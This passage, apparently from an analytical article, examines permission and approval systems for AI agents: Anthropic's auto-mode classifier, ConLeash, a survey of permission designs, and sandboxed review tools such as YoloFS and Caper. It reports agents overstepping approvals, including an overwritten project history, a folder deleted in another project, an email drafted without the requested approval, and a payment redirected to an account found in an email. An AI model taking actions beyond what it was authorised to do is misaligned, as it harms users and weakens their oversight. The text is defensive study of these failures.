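The 17% figure is the most relevant to authorisation, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the project's history. It found what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence" but didn't check whether that evidence covered the action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

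The alternative to auto mode is manual approval by a person, who may be tired. On the commands from the tester study, auto mode blocked 800 that the human had approved, while humans blocked six that auto mode would have allowed. Another 110 got past both. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

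Li and colleagues got a very different result when they replayed 50 real programming sessions. Using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, they counted 291 of 1,435 tool calls that crossed a boundary the user had approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of them and auto mode flagged six. In one session, auto mode let an agent that had been working in one project delete a folder in another, treating this as an ordinary local file operation. Many of the 291 calls were probably harmless, though. The researchers point out that auto mode mainly judges whether an action is dangerous, while ConLeash judges whether it goes beyond an earlier approval.

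### Can the user see who is deciding?

Another objection to model-based review is that users can neither inspect nor control it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions, and tried five commercial agents. They looked for low user effort, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that always gives the same answer for the same case. None of the 21 systems had all three. Twelve kept user effort low, and of those, five also had predictable enforcement and two had formal rules.

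The three qualities conflict because either users have to put effort into writing exact rules or a model has to guess the rules from ordinary language. Michael and Roesner still think one system can have all three, and they name AC4A as one of the systems that came closest.

The commercial agents mostly let users choose between being asked constantly and leaving the decision to a model. In May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it still created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log marked the call as not requiring approval. The other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make it ask every time. Michael and Roesner write that such designs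 reduce users' actual control while appearing to provide it.

The objection applies less to Claude Code's auto mode, which users can switch off and whose default rules they can read and change. But they still can't predict from those rules what the model will decide in a particular case. Only six of the 21 academic designs clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

### What does a yes show?

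Suppose Dana approves a payment of 100 dollars to account 9026, but the bill names a different account. Even if her approval is bound to that exact payment, it doesn't prove that she knew the accounts differed.

How much an approval reveals can be put as a ratio:

evidence from a yes = P(yes | the action is authorised) ÷ P(yes | it is not)

If a person approves both kinds of request equally often, the ratio is 1 and an approval gives no information about which kind of request it was. In the invoice study, the ratio was 1.7 for the conventional prompt (91.7% divided by 55.0%) and 3.6 for the ledger. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so their ratio could not exceed about 1.2 even if they approved every harmless one. A company that cites such a click as proof of authorisation is relying on very little evidence.

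Better evidence would therefore include tests of the approval step itself. Developers can occasionally insert a harmless fake request, as Anthropic did, and count how many people refuse it. They can also ask people what the action will do. Hossain and colleagues tested understanding this way, and the share of correct answers was 57.1% with the conventional prompt and 81.7% with the ledger. They also propose testing whether people notice when the screen's summary is deliberately wrong, an experiment that seems overdue.

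People can also judge an effect better after it has happened, if it can be undone. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a secret, because that can't be undone.

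Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, apply the same idea to automatic review. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment, because a command such as `npm run build` can do different things in different projects. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed, and keeps or discards the result. On tasks where a tool concealed the damage, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it was tested with a different classifier model, so its result isn't the product's own error rate.

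A bank transfer can't be rehearsed in a sealed environment, and it may be impossible to reverse. For Dana, the useful evidence has to be on the screen before she answers:

```
You asked:   pay the payee named in the bill
The bill:    account 4471
This call:   account 9026, found in an email
```

Approving this request would mean much more, because the screen shows the discrepancy. But the ledger also showed the restriction next to the facts, and people still approved 24.2% of the bad requests. If the mediator has enough information to draw this screen, it can already detect that the payment contradicts what Dana asked for. It could refuse the payment, and Dana could make a new request if the company really has changed its account.
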